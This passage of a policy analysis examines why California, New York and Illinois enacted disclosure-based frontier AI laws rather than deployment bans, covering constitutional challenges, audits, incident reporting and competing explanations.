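Restrictions on specific uses of AI often addressed harms that people had already suffered. Minnesota's legislators could picture a woman whose acquaintance had made a fake nude image of her. The frontier bills addressed risks such as a model helping to cause a pandemic, which had not happened and so had no victims who could testify.

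The committee analysis of SB 53 cited two experiments. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students tested whether people without specialist training could get chatbots to help them create a pandemic. Within an hour, they had got around the chatbots' safeguards and identified four possible pathogens. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it favoured toxic molecules, and it designed 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours.

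Neither experiment was ideal evidence for a law on frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, but the committee's account of the MIT exercise mentions no comparison group that used only a search engine. The drug-design system was a specialised tool built when no model had been trained with close to 10^26 operations, so SB 53 would not have covered it. It is better evidence for Newsom's complaint that a law limited to large models misses dangerous small ones.

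Public opinion was divided too. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. A governor who weakened a frontier bill would not have faced opposition from many angry victims or an overwhelming majority of voters.

But legislators in two states passed bans on future harm even though there were no victims. Illinois's biometric law is an even clearer counterexample. It passed without a dissenting vote, although its sponsor did not name anyone whose fingerprints a criminal had misused.

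The Hugging Face break-in happened after all three states had passed their laws, so it cannot have shaped them, but it gave later bills a real event to address. Afterwards, Hochul raised the idea of a kill switch and OpenAI asked California for stronger rules. No state has yet revived the deployment ban in response, but many legislatures had finished their sessions by then.

### Disclosure as a first step

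Supporters often present disclosure as a first step in regulation. An Illinois frontier bill included findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". SB 315 as enacted lacks such findings, but it requires a state agency to report annually from 2029 and recommend any changes to the law.

Wiener's first frontier bill contained a ban, however, as did the New York bill by Gounardes and Bores. Wiener settled for disclosure after California's governor rejected the ban, and Gounardes and Bores did so in exchange for their governor's signature. Calling the result a first step is a reasonable defense of the compromise, but it does not explain how the compromise came about.

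Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audits as a move from transparency to independent verification. Illinois legislators could build on duties that companies already had in California. So far, though, the audits check whether companies do what they promised, which is still far from a rule about which models they may release.

### Is disclosure safer in court?

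A legislature might also choose disclosure because it seems easier to defend against a constitutional challenge. Whether it is easier depends on what a company has to disclose. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and this protection covers companies too.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe him no fees, without saying that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under this test, a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

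In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court showed how limited that test is. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The justices voted 5 to 4 not to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion is a controversial subject.

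*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to the frontier laws. The case concerned a California law requiring large social media companies to tell the attorney general whether and how their policies defined hate speech, disinformation and several other categories, and how they enforced those policies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that X would probably win its challenge. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports were not commercial speech and forced a company to reveal its opinions on heated political questions. They were not commercial speech because they did not advertise anything or set out the terms of a sale. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

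Weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had ruled on a California law that made online businesses assess the risk that children would see harmful material. It found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment too, because it made companies give opinions about which speech was harmful.

A developer could use both rulings against SB 53. The law requires developers to describe how they judge catastrophic risk and to summarise their conclusions, which are partly matters of opinion. The framework they must publish does not sell anything. A developer might also argue that a model's instructions for making a weapon are words, so assessing that danger means assessing speech.

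California would have good replies. SB 53 concerns the developer's own product, and whether a model can help build a biological weapon is much more of a technical question than whether a post is hateful. Companies can also redact sensitive details, and they send some of the summaries to the state in confidence. A court could uphold some duties and reject others, because a report that someone stole a model's weights and that people died as a result is plainly factual, while a framework contains much more judgment. If a court struck down only the duty to publish a framework, the state would also lose the promises companies make in their frameworks, which it now enforces.

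No suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act seems to have reached a court yet. Bradford Newman of Eversheds Sutherland told Cybersecurity Law Report that a federal challenge to the RAISE Act was "almost guaranteed", and he expected it to rest on preemption and the law's burden on interstate commerce.

A deployment ban does not force anyone to speak, so *X Corp.* would be of little use against it. Developers could instead call "unreasonable risk" too vague, or argue, as xAI did in Colorado, that a model is itself a form of expression. Disclosure is therefore not clearly the legally safer choice. The Ninth Circuit issued both rulings before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and California still chose disclosure the following year, so legal caution was probably a minor reason at most.

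### What disclosure can achieve

Disclosure can turn a voluntary promise into a binding one, as it now does for large developers' frameworks in all three states.

Published frameworks could also help people who sue after a disaster. If criminals stole a model and used it to shut down a hospital network, patients' families might sue the developer for negligence. Courts in negligence cases often consider what other companies in the same business do, so the families' lawyers could compare the developer's security plans with those its rivals had published. Under SB 1047, judges would have had to compare developers' protocols in much the same way. The lawyers could also ask the court to order the developer to hand over redacted material, which SB 53 and the Illinois act both require it to keep for five years.

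The comparison works only if some companies publish demanding plans. If every developer promises little, a careless one will look normal. The California committee warned that when model cards vary in detail, some models may appear safer only because their developers wrote more. Illinois requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should at least make it easier for researchers to compare them.

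Incident reports could give legislators better evidence for future laws, but the state definitions leave out many near misses. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would require companies to report more of them, including thefts of model weights that injured nobody. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed that change but noted that the government could still act only on large events. States have even less power when they receive a worrying report today, because none of the three state laws lets officials stop a release on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

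### Can companies write their own rules?

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that SB 53 would let a company escape a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The group wanted federal agencies to set minimum standards, which they could draw from the companies' own best commitments. It preferred the RAISE Act to SB 53 because the act, at the time, required reasonable safeguards and forbade releases that created an unreasonable risk. Four months later, Hochul signed the amendment that removed both duties.

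Defenders can answer that officials may set a bad standard if they set it while the science is immature, and that a company's framework can improve as testing improves. Atleson told Cybersecurity Law Report that writing a framework "requires a lot of advanced planning and thinking", and that a developer must have tested its products enough "to tell a good story" about them.

That last remark also supports the critics' case, because a company can make a weak plan sound good. Borgia said that the words "foreseeable and material" in the definition of catastrophic risk let companies rule out dangers they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable.

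There is little public evidence yet on how the frameworks work in practice. The Future of Life Institute found weakened promises to pause, which supports the critics' claim that voluntary standards slip under competition. Defenders can reply that the new laws at least make a company publish and justify such a change. Determining whether the frameworks have made any model safer would require comparing what developers promised with what they did, and outsiders cannot see enough to do that.

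Illinois's auditors must have access to unredacted documents. They may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make their payment depend on the result. The developer may require them to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict the notes they take. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, even state officials who ask for the full report may receive a redacted copy, whereas SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full report. The Illinois audits cover only the section on frameworks and disclosure, so they will not directly check whether a developer has reported its incidents.

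An audit can show that a company broke its commitments but cannot require it to commit to more, so the critics' main objection will remain after 2028 unless legislators or regulators set minimum standards.

### How well the explanations fit

The table ranks the explanations from the best fit to the worst.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Worst evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies resisted liability more than publication | The cuts to SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Utah's mild bill failed |
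| Governors could veto | SB 1047 and the RAISE Act lost their bans at the governor's desk | Legislators dropped audits earlier |
| No agreed test of unreasonable risk | Illinois audits compliance and not danger | Two legislatures passed bans, and SB 53 lost sources of evidence |
| The threat of preemption favoured modest, uniform laws | The three laws share most definitions | The 2024 veto, Illinois's audits and Utah |
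| Sponsors chose disclosure as a first step | Illinois built on earlier disclosure laws | The sponsors began with bans |
| The harm had no victims | Proposals grew bolder after the Hugging Face break-in | Illinois's biometric law passed unanimously |

Company resistance was the most important cause because it explains the changes made both before and after a bill reached the governor, as well as which provisions survived. Legislators kept requirements for documents that large developers already produced and removed most of the provisions that would have let a court or an outsider judge them. The veto was nearly as important, since lobbying alone had not persuaded either legislature to drop its ban.

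These two explanations do not show why the compromise took the form of disclosure. Legislators could have kept the ban but reduced the fines, or limited the ban to a few clearly defined dangers. The lack of an agreed test matters more here, because even a narrow ban would have required a judge to decide how much risk was too much.

Utah does not fit the general pattern. Its bill had no ban to remove and failed because of federal opposition to a state law. The threat of preemption helps to explain that failure, but by the same explanation, a bill this modest should have been relatively safe.

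The ranking is tentative because the cases are not independent. New York's final act and Illinois's law both copied much of SB 53, so the choice of disclosure in three states goes back largely to one decision in California. A better test would be a state that wrote its own frontier bill and whose governor had no large technology industry to protect and faced no pressure from Washington.
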